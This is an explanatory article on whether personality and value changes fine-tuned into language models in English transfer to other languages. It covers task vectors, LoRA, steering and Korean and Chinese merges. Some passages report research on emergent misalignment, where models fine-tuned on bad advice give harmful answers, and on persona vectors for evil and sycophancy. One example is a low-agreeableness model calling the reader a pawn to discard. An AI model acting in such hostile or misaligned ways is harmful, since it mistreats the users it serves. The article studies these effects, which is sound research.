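# Do personality and value changes trained in English appear when a language model replies in other languages?

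## Trait and value deltas, and what it means for one to appear in another language

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that developers first set by pretraining the model on a very large body of text, usually in many languages. They then adjust the weights by fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on examples of the behaviour they want. Fine-tuning can teach a skill, such as summarising, or give the model something like a character, such as a cheerful manner or a settled unwillingness to help with certain requests. Most of the text used to train character is in English, but the models answer people in dozens of languages. It is an open question how far a character learned from English examples shows in a Korean or Swahili reply.

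### Deltas and scaling coefficients

Suppose a model has weights θ_start, and fine-tuning moves them to θ_tuned. The delta is the difference between the two, weight by weight:

δ = θ_tuned − θ_start

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, introduced such differences under the name "task vectors" and showed that one can edit models by adding and subtracting them. The recipe is to multiply the delta by a number, the scaling coefficient λ, and add the result to a host model of the same architecture:

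θ_new = θ_host + λδ

If the host is the original model before fine-tuning, a coefficient of 1 reproduces the fine-tuned model exactly. A coefficient of 0.5 moves the weights half as far, 2 moves them twice as far, and a negative coefficient moves them in the opposite direction. Changing the coefficient requires no further training.

Ilharco and colleagues tested whether subtracting a delta reduces a behavior. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, on internet comments rated highly toxic, which raised the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 57%. Subtracting the resulting delta from the original model lowered the share to 0.8%. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. A random delta of the same size left toxicity at 4.8%, so the reduction came from the delta's particular direction.

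Sun, Baek and Kim (2025) applied the same arithmetic to personality in *Personality Vector*. They fine-tuned Meta's open-weight Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separately on ten sets of dialogues, each expressing one trait at a high or low level. Subtracting the starting weights gave ten deltas, which they call personality vectors. As they raised the coefficient from 0.1 to 2.0, the score for the matching trait tracked it with a correlation above 0.9. They could set agreeableness anywhere from 1.1 to 4.9 on a five-point scale. With the low-agreeableness vector at a coefficient of 1, the model said it was interested only in people who could help it. At 2, it called the reader a pawn and promised to discard them after use.

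Subtracting vectors to reverse a trait worked less well. Subtracting the high-extraversion vector lowered the extraversion score from 2.80 to 1.35, as expected. Subtracting the low-trait vectors should have raised the scores, but in Sun and colleagues' table all five are below those of the unedited model, although their text says they rose. Agreeableness, for instance, fell from 4.24 to 3.60. Some answers also turned into disclaimers that an AI has no feelings. Sun and colleagues attribute the loss of natural conversation to overlap between the vectors, since each contains general conversational habits as well as its trait, and subtraction removes both.

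A delta therefore reflects whatever its training examples had in common, including the fact that they were in English. The subtraction does not separate the trait from the language in which the model learned it. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) also cautions that deltas interact in a highly nonlinear system, so adding them can produce behaviour that a simple linear account would not predict.

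### Low-rank adapters

Many deltas come from low-rank adapters, or LoRA, a fine-tuning method that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) proposed in *LoRA* and that trains far fewer numbers than full fine-tuning. LoRA freezes each chosen weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product BA has the same shape as W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers; with a rank of 8, B and A together hold 65,536. The model then computes with W + BA. Since BA is the new weights minus the old ones, it is a delta like any other, and one can scale it, merge it into the model or subtract it again. A low-rank product can express only some of the changes that full fine-tuning could make, but Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could suffice on GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model.

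### Traits, values and the Big Five

Most work on personality deltas borrows its traits from psychology. The Big Five are openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. *The Big-Five Trait Taxonomy* (John and Srivastava, 1999) recounts how psychologists arrived at them. They collected the words people use to describe themselves and others, asked people to rate one another on those words, and looked for ratings that rose and fell together. Five broad groups kept recurring. Each covers many narrower characteristics, so a high extraversion score may reflect talkativeness, assertiveness, energy or a mix of these.

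A language model's traits have to show in its text. *BIG5-CHAT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) summarises earlier research on how each trait appears in people's wording. The table puts these findings next to the adjectives that John and Srivastava list.

| Trait | Typical adjectives | Signs in wording |
|---|---|---|
| Openness (earlier "culture") | intellectual, polished, independent-minded | intellectual and cultural language |
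| Conscientiousness | orderly, responsible, dependable | words about achievement, little impulsiveness |
| Extraversion | talkative, assertive, energetic | social words and positive emotion |
| Agreeableness | good-natured, cooperative, trustful | communal and affectionate expressions |
| Neuroticism | the reverse of calm and not easily upset | frequent negative emotion |

Li and colleagues also built the training data that Sun and colleagues used. They fine-tuned text generators on 846,304 Facebook posts, each with its author's Big Five scores, then used the generators to write replies in 10,000 everyday social scenarios. This produced 100,000 short dialogues, 20,000 for each trait, half high and half low. The high and low replies answer the same opening line, so the trait is the main difference between them.

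The usual measure of personality traits is the Big Five Inventory (BFI). In *The Next Big Five Inventory (BFI-2)*, Soto and John describe the original version as 44 short phrases, such as "Is outgoing, sociable" and "Is a reliable worker", and say a person can complete it in five to ten minutes. Each answer is a number from 1 to 5. Some items are scored in reverse, so a 1 becomes a 5, according to the University of Salford's *Big Five Inventory (BFI)* information page.

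Language models often give unreliable answers to self-report questionnaires, so Sun and colleagues turned the items into interview questions. The model replied in ordinary prose, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rated the replies from 1 to 5. A model's "extraversion score" in such a study is therefore another model's judgement of its writing. On a sample of 400 replies, GPT-4o's ratings correlated at 0.92 with those of human raters.

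A trait is how a model tends to behave whatever the subject, while a value is what it endorses or refuses to endorse. If someone asks a model whether an employer may read its staff's private messages, the model's values determine whether it approves, and its traits affect how warm or curt the answer is and how many anxious qualifications it includes. Two models with quite different personalities could reach the same verdict, so a test of values counts verdicts, choices or refusals.

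The boundary between traits and values is not sharp, however. When the low-agreeableness model wrote that it would use people and discard them, its tone was hostile, but it was also endorsing exploitation. A delta meant to change one can also change the other, but evidence that a tone carries over into another language does not establish that a moral judgment will.

### Three ways to test a second language

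Researchers speak of "cross-lingual transfer" in at least three different situations, and a result from one does not settle the others.

The most direct test is to apply an English-trained delta to a multilingual model and write to it in another language, such as Turkish. The edited weights are the same ones that produce the trait in English, so only the language of the conversation changes. If the trait is weaker in Turkish, the edit may have less effect on Turkish text, or the model may write poor Turkish even without the edit.

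Alternatively, a researcher may add the trait delta to a host that someone has already adapted to Turkish. If both models began from the same starting weights, the sum is

θ_new = θ_start + αδ_language + βδ_trait

with a separate coefficient for each delta. Sun and colleagues built Korean and Chinese models in this way and reported that personality moved in the intended direction. Here two edits share one set of weights and may interfere with each other. A failure could come from the merge and have little to do with the language. A success, for its part, does not show what the unadapted multilingual model would have done, because the host has had extra training in the language under test.

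Steering adds a vector, or direction, to a model's activations (the numbers each layer produces as the model processes text) and leaves the weights unchanged. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) gives a method for finding trait directions and applies it to 240 traits. For each trait, the researchers wrote five pairs of system prompts (standing instructions to the model), with one prompt in each pair encouraging the trait and the other discouraging it. They collected replies under both, had a judge score how strongly each reply expressed the trait, and subtracted the average activations of the discouraged replies from those of the encouraged ones. In a cross-language test, the prompts that define the direction are in English and the model then works in Turkish.

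Steering results are relevant to deltas because both methods try to produce the same behaviour from English material. But *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) argues that steering and fine-tuning can express different functions. An English steering vector that works in Turkish is therefore some evidence, but not proof, that an English delta would work there too.

### Outcomes and the transfer ratio

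When an English-trained delta meets another language, there are four broad possibilities:

- The trait or value appears at about the strength it has in English.
- It appears, but more weakly.
- It is absent, or it moves in the opposite direction.
- The reply itself fails: it becomes incoherent, or it slips into English although the prompt was in another language.

The last of these can be mistaken for one of the others. If a model answers a Turkish question in lively English, a judge that reads both languages may record a strong extraversion effect, even though the model didn't reply in Turkish. A judge will usually give incoherent text some score too. The disclaimers that Sun and colleagues saw after subtraction cause the same problem within English, because a judge may rate a model that declines to describe its feelings as calm or reserved. A careful study therefore checks the language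 and fluency of each reply before scoring the trait.

The transfer ratio puts a number on the remaining cases. It divides the shift that a delta causes in the other language by the shift that it causes in English, on the same measure and with the same coefficient:

transfer ratio = (score with delta − score without delta, other language) ÷ (score with delta − score without delta, English)

Suppose a high-extraversion delta raises a model's BFI score in English from 2.8 to 4.4, a shift of 1.6. In Swahili the same delta raises it from 3.2 to 4.0, a shift of 0.8. The transfer ratio is 0.8 ÷ 1.6, or 0.5. Comparing only the final scores, 4.0 and 4.4, would make the Swahili effect look nearly complete, because the model already scored higher in Swahili before the edit. A ratio of 1 means equal shifts, 0 means no shift in the other language, and a negative ratio means a shift in the opposite direction.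 A ratio above 1 means the shift is larger in the other language than in English.

The ratio is less reliable when the English shift is small. In the English results of Sun and colleagues, fine-tuning for low agreeableness moved the score from 4.24 to 1.33, while fine-tuning for low neuroticism moved it only from 2.57 to 2.20. An error of 0.2 points in the second language would change the ratio by about 0.07 for agreeableness and by more than 0.5 for neuroticism. The limits of the scale can also distort the ratio. The unedited model scored 4.24 for openness and the high-openness model scored 5.0, the maximum, so the score could not have shown any further increase in the trait. If the model began at 3.5 in another language, it would have more room to rise, and the ratio could exceed 1 for that reason alone.

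### Resource level

A language's resource level is the amount of text in it available for training. Developers seldom publish full details of their training data, so researchers often estimate resource level from a language's share of the pages in Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web. English has by far the largest share, and Korean and Chinese have much larger shares than Yoruba or Quechua. The number of speakers is a poor guide, because a language with tens of millions of speakers may have little text online.

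Common Crawl share gives only a rough estimate because developers filter web pages, add books and other material, and may deliberately oversample small languages. Models can also learn a language partly from text in a closely related one. Two models may therefore have very different abilities in the same language.

A low transfer ratio is also harder to interpret in a low-resource language. A model that has seen little Yoruba may fail to express extraversion in Yoruba because the English-trained change does not transfer, or because the model can barely hold a conversation in the language. Testing the unedited model on ordinary Yoruba tasks, and prompting it in Yoruba to act extraverted, would help distinguish these explanations. If it can follow that instruction but the delta has no effect, poor command of Yoruba is unlikely to be the reason.

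## Why a change learned in English could reach other languages

A change trained only on English can alter a Yoruba reply only through computations that the model performs for both languages. Whether to expect any transfer therefore depends on how much of its processing a multilingual model shares between languages, and at which stage.

### Shared meaning in the middle layers

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token's activation passes through a stack of layers (32 in the smaller Llama models), and each layer adds to it. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's activation into probabilities for the next token. In activation patching, researchers replace an activation at any layer with one from a different prompt and see how the output changes.

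Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, tested whether Llama 2 7B handles a word's meaning separately from its language. They used two translation prompts, one to translate the German word for "book" into Italian and the other to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. They then patched the second prompt by copying in the activation at the last token of the first, one layer at a time. When they patched layers 0 to 11, the model still produced "lemon" in Chinese. At layers 12 to 16 it produced "lemon" in Italian, and at later layers "book" in Italian. Patching layers 12 to 16 therefore changed the output language without changing the concept, which shows that the model determines the language before the concept.

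This left open whether the model has one concept of a book shared by all languages or a separate one for each language, with a way of translating between each pair. To find out, Dumas and colleagues averaged the activations for one concept over prompts in five input languages (German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian) and put the average into the French-to-Chinese prompt. The probability of the right Chinese word rose, whereas a blend of five separate concepts should have interfered with the translation. Averaging over different prompts in a single pair of languages gave no such gain, so the mixture of languages mattered. The result held in five other models, including Aya 23 8B, which its developers trained specifically to be multilingual.

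The concepts were simple, such as books and lemons, and Dumas and colleagues caution that more complex ones might behave differently. The idea of politeness may differ more between Dutch and Chinese than the idea of a lemon does.

*Can you map it to English?* (Ravisankar, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested whole questions rather than single words. On a multiple-choice reading test, Llama 3.1 8B answered 80.3% of questions correctly in English and 69.3% in Italian. The researchers took the 148 questions it got right in English but wrong in Italian, and copied the activations from the English runs into the Italian runs. Doing this at layer 14, at the second-to-last token, corrected 68.9% of the errors. Copying might sometimes have passed along only the letter of the right answer, so they repeated the test with activations from unrelated English questions that had the same answer letter. For 41.2%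 of the questions, only activations from the matching English question worked. The later layers could therefore use an English representation of the content to finish an Italian task. However, the model only had to answer with a single letter, so the experiment did not test written Italian, where a personality would have to show.

### How much the languages share

Liu and Niehues (2025), in *Middle-Layer Representation Alignment for Cross-Lingual Transfer in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, measured the overlap for 35 languages. They took 997 sentences with translations, averaged each sentence's activations at a given layer, and checked whether the closest match in another language was its translation. Accuracy over all 1,190 language directions peaked in the middle layers of both Llama 3 and Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 2.5, but stayed below 50% even there. Low-resource languages reached less than half the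 average accuracy. Ravisankar and colleagues found a similar ordering with their own measures, with Spanish and German closer to English than Hindi and Thai were.

Fine-tuning barely changes this overlap. Liu and Niehues trained both models to label the details in spoken commands, such as the time of an alarm. Average matching accuracy went from 39.1% to 39.4% in Llama 3 and from 21.4% to 20.9% in Qwen 2.5, and training on English alone did not change it either. Personality training may differ, but if it follows the same pattern, a change trained in English would have to rely on the overlap that already existed after pretraining.

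Models' activations also contain signals specific to each language. In *Language Directions in Multilingual LLMs*, Kim and Lee (2026) trained small classifiers to identify whether a text was in English, Spanish, Chinese, French or German from the activations of six models. Accuracy rose by 73.5 to 80.7 percentage points between the initial token embedding and the first layer after it. In five of the six models, a linear classifier did about as well as a more flexible one, so the models represent a text's language largely as directions in activation space. All five languages have plenty of text online, and the pattern may be less clear for languages with less, such as Yoruba.

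*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) identifies a small set of features (recurring patterns of activation) in the final layers that help turn shared content into a particular language. By intervening on these features, the researchers could suppress one language and substitute another. They attribute poor performance outside English partly to weak clustering in the middle layers and partly to weak features in the late ones. A tokenizer biased toward English adds to the problem, because the early layers must reassemble words from fragments. A trait could therefore be present in the middle layers during a Swahili conversation but show only weakly in the reply, because the late layers do a poor job of turning it into Swahili.

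Measuring the overlap between two languages is not enough to predict how much will transfer. Liu and Niehues found that languages with better middle-layer matching gained more from training in other languages. But when they gave Qwen 2.5 extra training to increase the overlap, the labelling score in the languages they targeted rose from 41.6 to 46.5, while average matching accuracy stayed at about 21%.

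Veitsman, Liu and Schütze (2026), in *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer*, studied XLM-R, an older and much smaller model that classifies text rather than writing it. They first trained the model to bring pairs of languages closer together, then fine-tuned it on English tasks and tested it in nine languages. The alignment measures improved, but with full fine-tuning, average accuracy stayed within four points of the original model's. The weight changes needed for alignment were often nearly at right angles to those needed for the task. Overlap between two languages is therefore a reason to expect some transfer, but it only roughly indicates how much.

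### A rank-one delta, worked through

What partial sharing means for a delta is easiest to see in the smallest possible low-rank adapter. At rank one, the weight change is the product of a single column, b, and a single row, a. Let h be the activation that enters the layer and λ the scaling coefficient. The edited layer then computes

(W + λbaᵀ)h = Wh + λ(a·h)b

The dot product a·h is a single number that is large when h points the same way as a, zero when the two are at right angles, and negative when they point in opposite directions. The delta adds a multiple of b to the output, and a·h determines the size and sign of that multiple. This is usually described as reading along a and writing along b. A rank-8 adapter adds eight such terms, each with its own pair of directions.

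Training on English text influences the direction of the vector a. In plain gradient descent, each step adds some multiple of the activation passing through the layer to a. The trained a is therefore its random starting value plus a weighted sum of activations from English text. Anything those activations have in common can end up in a, including the part that marks the text as English.

Take three directions of length one, all at right angles to each other: s for content that languages share, e for English, and w for some other language. Suppose the delta reads along

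a = 0.8s + 0.6e

and an English sentence produces the activation h = 1.0s + 0.5e. The strength of the push is

a·h = 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1

A sentence in a low-resource language produces h = 0.5s + 0.8w. The delta does not respond to w at all, so

a·h = 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

That is 0.36 of the English push. The table adds two further cases for comparison.

| Sentence | Activation h | Push a·h | Ratio to English |
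|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0s + 0.5e | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| Language with much training text | 0.9s + 0.5w | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Low-resource language | 0.5s + 0.8w | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Language partly opposed to the English direction | 0.5s − 0.8e | −0.08 | −0.07 |

Two losses produce the 0.36. The low-resource sentence has half as much of the shared component, which by itself would give a ratio of 0.5. Also, 0.3 of the delta's English push of 1.1 comes from the English component, which the other language lacks. That leaves 0.8 out of 1.1, or 0.73, and 0.5 × 0.73 is 0.36. The last row shows that a trait could even reverse if a language's activations point away from the English direction, because the English part of a then works against the shared part.

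A larger coefficient does not fix the imbalance, because it also strengthens the push in English. Matching the current English push in the low-resource language would mean multiplying the coefficient by 2.75, which would raise the English push from 1.1 to about 3.0. Sun and colleagues' low-agreeableness vector already produced open contempt for the reader at a coefficient of 2. A developer could use a different coefficient for each language, but a single set of merged weights applies the same one to all of them.

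This is a linear simplification, and real models differ from it in several ways. Many rescale activations before a layer uses them. If both example activations were first scaled to length one, the ratio would be 0.43 instead of 0.36. A real delta also changes many matrices in many layers, with nonlinear steps between them, and a later layer may amplify or cancel a weak push. Actual language directions are not exactly at right angles. Finally, the 0.36 compares pushes inside one layer, whereas the transfer ratio compares scores on a trait test, and a small push might be enough to change the model's choice of words.

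### What steering leaves out

Steering adds a vector v to the activation whatever the input:

h_new = h + λv

Steering involves no dot product, so in the example it would push the low-resource sentence exactly as hard as the English one. If an English steering vector makes a model more extraverted in Turkish, that shows that the direction v, once present, has the right effect on Turkish text. It does not show that Turkish text would trigger a delta that writes along v. A failure is more informative about deltas, because if v does nothing in Turkish at a strength that works in English, a delta that writes along v will probably do little there either, however strongly Turkish text triggers it.

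*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that some deltas behave like steering vectors in practice, which makes this distinction matter less in those cases. The researchers fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 12B on several tasks, including one that trained it to always pick the safer of two options. They then recorded what a single-layer adapter added to the activations at 20 tokens of a training example and at 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. The adapter had rank 64, so the vectors it added could have spanned 64 directions, but nearly all of them lay along one line. On the safe-choice task and its risky counterpart, steering vectors trained from scratch worked at least as well as the adapters.

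Their comparison ignored the length of the vectors, so it is compatible with the rank-one picture, where the direction stays fixed and the strength varies. But *a* may respond mainly to something present in all text. In that case, a Swahili sentence would trigger the delta about as strongly as an English one, and the ratio of 0.36 would be much too low. Wang and colleagues varied the subject of the text but not its language, so their results don't show whether this is the case.

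They also converted the vector for safe behaviour, the direction that the adapter wrote along, directly into scores for words in the model's vocabulary. The ten highest-scoring entries included "cautious" in English, a Chinese word for reducing, a Kannada word for less and part of a Russian word for lowering. The direction was apparently not confined to English, but the evidence is thin because "clarinet" was also in the top ten and the vectors for other tasks gave no interpretable words.

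Fine-tuning does not always have the same effect as adding a steering vector. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025), trained steering vectors produced most of the improvement in mathematics that full fine-tuning did, and low-rank adapters usually made up the rest. The paper attributes the difference to the adapters' finer control over what they add. Some traits may need such control. For example, a model that should be warm to a grieving user and brisk with a spammer has to adjust its tone to the input, so its behaviour in Turkish depends on whether Turkish text triggers the right tone.

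### Trait directions that exist before fine-tuning

The mathematics paper's working assumption is that a steering vector can only amplify features the model already has. Wang and colleagues similarly propose that the original model already represents the general concept, and that training an adapter draws on that representation because it is an easy way to fit the examples. If the same is true of personality, training on a few thousand extraverted replies in English could strengthen a direction for extraversion that the model had already formed in pretraining, possibly from text in many languages.

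Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for such directions in copies of OLMo-3-7B saved at different points in its training. They studied persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits, for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour. They could extract working vectors after only 0.22% of pretraining, and vectors from early copies still steered the finished chat model. The directions kept changing, however, and the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final versions, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The traits also emerged at different times, and humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining.

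Most of this held in Apertus-8B, a multilingual model, from the earliest available copy, saved 1.4% of the way through training. The exception was evil, where vectors from copies trained on fewer than 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the chat version. For most of the traits, then, the basis for steering existed before assistant training began.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested whether fine-tuning uses a persona structure already present in the model. Emergent misalignment is the finding that a model fine-tuned on bad advice about one subject may start giving harmful answers about others. Before any such fine-tuning, Nadaf ran identical responses through Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct under two system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful. Because the responses were identical, the difference in activations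 reflected the described speaker. This difference defined a persona subspace, a small set of directions in the model's activations. The subspaces from four unrelated subject areas overlapped about 657 times as much as random ones would.

Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing the persona subspace from its activations at every step. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0%. Removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. Adding the persona subspace to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

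Applying the same removal to the weight gradients, so that training could not change the weights along those directions, left the share of misaligned answers almost unchanged, at 26.6% compared with 26.7% without it. Nadaf interprets this to mean that the model expresses the persona through these activation directions, but that the weight changes producing it lie along other directions. If so, one has to run the model and look at its activations to tell whether a delta will produce a trait, because checking whether the delta's weights line up with the trait's direction is not enough.

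Removing the subspace from the activations also eliminated the narrow behaviour the training was meant to instil, so it may have taken away the model's ability to play any bad character. The activation and gradient experiments trained different sets of matrices, and each can be compared only with its own control. All the results come from one model that had already been instruction-trained, so they do not show when the subspace formed.

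Neither the pretraining study nor Nadaf's experiment shows by itself that languages share these directions. A model, even a multilingual one like Apertus, could form an early and stable direction for rudeness in English and a different one for rudeness in Korean, and tests in English would give the same results.

### Predictions

If the theory is right, a change trained in English should usually move a trait in the same direction in other languages, but by less. The transfer ratio should be below 1 and fall as the shared component gets weaker. It should tend to be lowest in low-resource languages, even those in which the model can hold a decent conversation. Measurements of persona directions in 31 languages are one way to check whether the shared component is weaker in those languages.

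As long as the effects stay small, changing the coefficient should change them proportionally in English and the other language, leaving the ratio roughly constant. At high coefficients, English scores will reach the top of the scale first, which inflates the ratio, so measurements at modest coefficients are more trustworthy.

Changes to what a model says should carry over to other languages better than changes to how it words its replies. A refusal depends on what a request means, which the middle layers represent in a form partly shared across languages. A habit of using exclamation marks or English slang depends more on the final layers. This also suggests that misalignment learned in English should spread to other languages more readily than a verbal habit, and that an adapter confined to the middle layers should transfer better than one confined to the last few.

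Adding a second language to the training data should help a good deal. Suppose a is proportional to the sum of the training activations. With only the English activation from the example, the low-resource push would be 0.40 of the English one. With equal amounts of English and the low-resource language, a would be proportional to 1.5s + 0.5e + 0.8w, and the ratio would rise to 0.79. A third language that was not in the training data would gain less, because the delta would still not respond to the component specific to that language.

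The most telling test compares steering with a delta in the same language, when both write along the same direction. If steering works in Swahili and the delta does not, Swahili text is failing to trigger the delta. If neither works, the direction itself probably does not produce the trait in Swahili. If the delta works about as well in Swahili as in English, even though the two languages overlap little in the middle layers, that would be evidence against the read-and-write account and for the near-constant push that Wang and colleagues observed.

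## Merging English personality vectors into Korean and Chinese models

Sun and colleagues came closest to directly testing whether English-trained personality changes carry over to other languages. In a short experiment, they added their ten personality vectors to a Korean and a Chinese version of Llama. Most scores moved in the intended direction. The gap between the high-trait and low-trait versions was about half as wide in Korean as in English, and about 70% as wide in Chinese. Both models had already received extra training in the language they were tested in.

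### Adding a chat delta to a language-adapted model

The recipe of combining a language delta with a behaviour delta goes back to Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Chat Vector*. Meta had released Llama 2 in two forms, a base model that only continues text and a chat model that follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. Both worked best in English. Several groups had given the base model further pretraining on Chinese or Korean text, which taught it the language but not how to hold a conversation. Repeating Meta's chat training in each language would have required people to rate answers in that language. Huang and colleagues instead subtracted the base model from the chat model and added the difference, the chat vector, to the language-adapted model:

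θ_new = θ_adapted + (θ_chat − θ_base)

GPT-4 scored the models' replies to 80 translated test questions out of 10. A Korean model with the chat vector scored 6.08, while one with ordinary fine-tuning instead scored 4.15. The Traditional Chinese equivalents scored 7.03 and 6.13, respectively.

The safety results are more relevant to values. Huang and colleagues took a Traditional Chinese model that already had some conversational fine-tuning in Chinese and tested it with and without the chat vector, using 200 prompts in each of seven categories. The vector cut the share of unsafe replies from 66.0% to 7.5% for insults and from 37.5% to 2.5% for crime. Almost every reply was in Chinese both with and without the vector, so switching to English does not explain the drop. Refusal behavior learned mainly in English therefore appeared in Chinese, at least in a model with plenty of Chinese training.

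The same vector did make another model switch to English. When Huang and colleagues added it to Chinese-LLaMA, a different adaptation that had been pretrained but not fine-tuned for conversation, only 20.9% of the replies to safety prompts were in Chinese. Halving the vector's coefficient raised this to 99.9%, but the score on the translated questions fell from 7.07 to 4.61, and unsafe replies in the insult category rose from 2.5% to 47.5%. Much of the apparent safety at full strength may therefore have come from the model answering in English. When the vector was added at half strength to a fine-tuned version of the same Chinese model, all the replies were in Chinese, with almost no loss of quality or safety.

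A behaviour delta can thus change the language of the replies, depending on the balance between the two coefficients. The Korean model answered all the general questions in Korean, but Huang and colleagues did not run the safety prompts on it.

### How the personality merge worked

For the Korean test, Sun and colleagues used a publicly available instruction model that someone else had fine-tuned from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same model from which the personality vectors start. This allowed them to add both deltas to the original weights:

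θ_new = θ_Llama + 0.6 δ_Korean + 1.4 δ_personality

The Chinese model, Llama3.1-8B-Chinese-Chat, appears only in a footnote. Sun and colleagues give no coefficients for it and do not say which Chinese questionnaire they used.

To limit interference between the two deltas, Sun and colleagues applied DARE (short for "drop and rescale"), a method from Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*. DARE sets each entry of a delta to zero with probability p, chosen at random, and divides the surviving entries by 1 − p. If p is 0.5, about half the entries disappear and the rest double. For an entry of size d, the average result is

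p × 0 + (1 − p) × d/(1 − p) = d

so the delta adds the same amount to a layer's output on average as it did before. Each output sums thousands of entries, and the random errors partly cancel.

If two deltas each lose half their entries independently, both keep their entries at only a quarter of the weights, so they overlap less. But the average output of a merged layer is the same as with plain addition, so less overlap does not guarantee a better merge. The evidence for using DARE here comes from an experiment in which Sun and colleagues merged five personality vectors at once in English. DARE raised the average correlation between coefficient and trait score from 0.58 to 0.65. They used a drop rate of 0.5 in that experiment and do not state the rate for Korean.

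DARE can fail on large deltas, which is a risk when a delta encodes a language. Yu and colleagues found that fine-tuning usually changes each weight by less than 0.002, and that they could then drop 90% of the delta's entries with little loss. Long additional pretraining can change weights by around 0.03. They showed the problem with a coding model fine-tuned from Code Llama, which is Llama 2 trained on a further 500 billion tokens of code-related data. When they computed the delta from Llama 2, which included that pretraining, dropping 10% of the entries cut the score on a programming test from 63.4% to zero. A Korean delta that included extensive pretraining could fail in the same way. The one Sun and colleagues used apparently did not, because they report only a slight loss on a Korean translation of AlpacaEval, a test of how well a model follows instructions.

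The personality test was the Korean version of the Big Five Inventory, with the same interview format and GPT-4o scoring as in English. The standard system prompt told the model to imagine that it was a real person rather than a language model.

### Scores in Korean and Chinese

The "low" and "high" columns give the score after merging the low-trait or high-trait vector for the trait in that row.

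| Trait | Korean low | Korean base | Korean high | Chinese low | Chinese base | Chinese high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.10 | 4.46 | 4.60 | 3.20 | 3.32 | 4.90 |
| Conscientiousness | 2.38 | 4.00 | 3.38 | 2.11 | 3.20 | 4.67 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.15 | 4.44 | 2.13 | 2.25 | 3.75 |
| Agreeableness | 2.56 | 3.89 | 4.33 | 2.22 | 3.11 | 4.22 |
| Neuroticism | 2.25 | 2.58 | 3.13 | 2.00 | 1.43 | 4.00 |

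Merging moved 18 of the 20 scores in the intended direction from the base score. The exceptions were high conscientiousness in Korean, which fell from 4.00 to 3.38, and low neuroticism in Chinese, which rose from 1.43 to 2.00. Still, the high-trait model scored above the low-trait model for every trait in both languages. If the vectors had no effect and either order were equally likely for each pair, all ten pairs would come out in the right order about once in a thousand tries.

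Four of the 18 individual shifts are below 0.2 points, including low openness and low extraversion in Chinese, which moved by 0.12 each. Sun and colleagues say they repeated all experiments five times with some randomness in the model's sampling, but they give no error bars or confidence intervals. Readers therefore can't tell from the published scores whether shifts this small are more than noise.

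The merged scores may not be averages of five runs, judging by their decimals. The standard BFI has ten items for openness, nine each for conscientiousness and agreeableness, and eight each for extraversion and neuroticism. If GPT-4o rates each answer with a whole number, one run of a nine-item scale can produce 4.67 (42 ÷ 9) but not 4.70. Seventeen of the 20 merged scores are values that a single run could produce. Averages of five runs would usually fall between these values, as several of the base scores do.

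The three merged scores that do not fit are the Korean scores for high conscientiousness, low conscientiousness and high extraversion. They would fit if the table had swapped the merged scores for these two traits, since 3.38 and 2.38 are possible on an eight-item scale and 4.44 on a nine-item one. High conscientiousness would then be 4.44, above the base of 4.00, and all ten Korean scores would have moved as intended. This is a guess from rounding. A difference in the Korean questionnaire or scoring could also have produced the pattern, and the raw answers would show whether the scores were swapped.

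The Chinese neuroticism result needs a different explanation, because both the high and low vectors made the model more neurotic. The base model scored 1.43, and the score rose to 4.00 with the high vector and 2.00 with the low one. Something the vectors share could have caused this. For example, all of them come from casual, human-sounding dialogue, and a model that answers like a person may report more worry than one that answers like an assistant. The floor of the scale may also have contributed, since a model that starts at 1.43 can hardly score lower.

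Another possible cause is the base score. Sun and colleagues do not define the "Base" row for these languages. It could be the original Korean or Chinese model, with its language delta at full strength, or a version with the delta scaled to 0.6 and no personality vector. If it is the original model, each shift combines the effect of adding a personality vector with the effect of removing 40% of the language delta. Separating these effects would require scoring the rescaled model without a personality vector.

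### Comparison with English

The high-trait and low-trait models contain the same amount of the language delta, so subtracting the low-trait score from the high-trait score avoids the problem with the base row. The next table compares the resulting gaps with those between Sun and colleagues' English fine-tuned models. Each ratio is the gap in the other language divided by the English gap.

| Trait | English gap | Korean gap | Korean ratio | Chinese gap | Chinese ratio |
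|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 2.94 | 1.50 | 0.51 | 1.70 | 0.58 |
| Conscientiousness | 2.87 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 2.56 | 0.89 |
| Extraversion | 2.53 | 1.44 | 0.57 | 1.62 | 0.64 |
| Agreeableness | 3.36 | 1.77 | 0.53 | 2.00 | 0.60 |
| Neuroticism | 2.18 | 0.88 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.92 |
| Mean | 2.78 | 1.32 | 0.47 | 1.98 | 0.71 |

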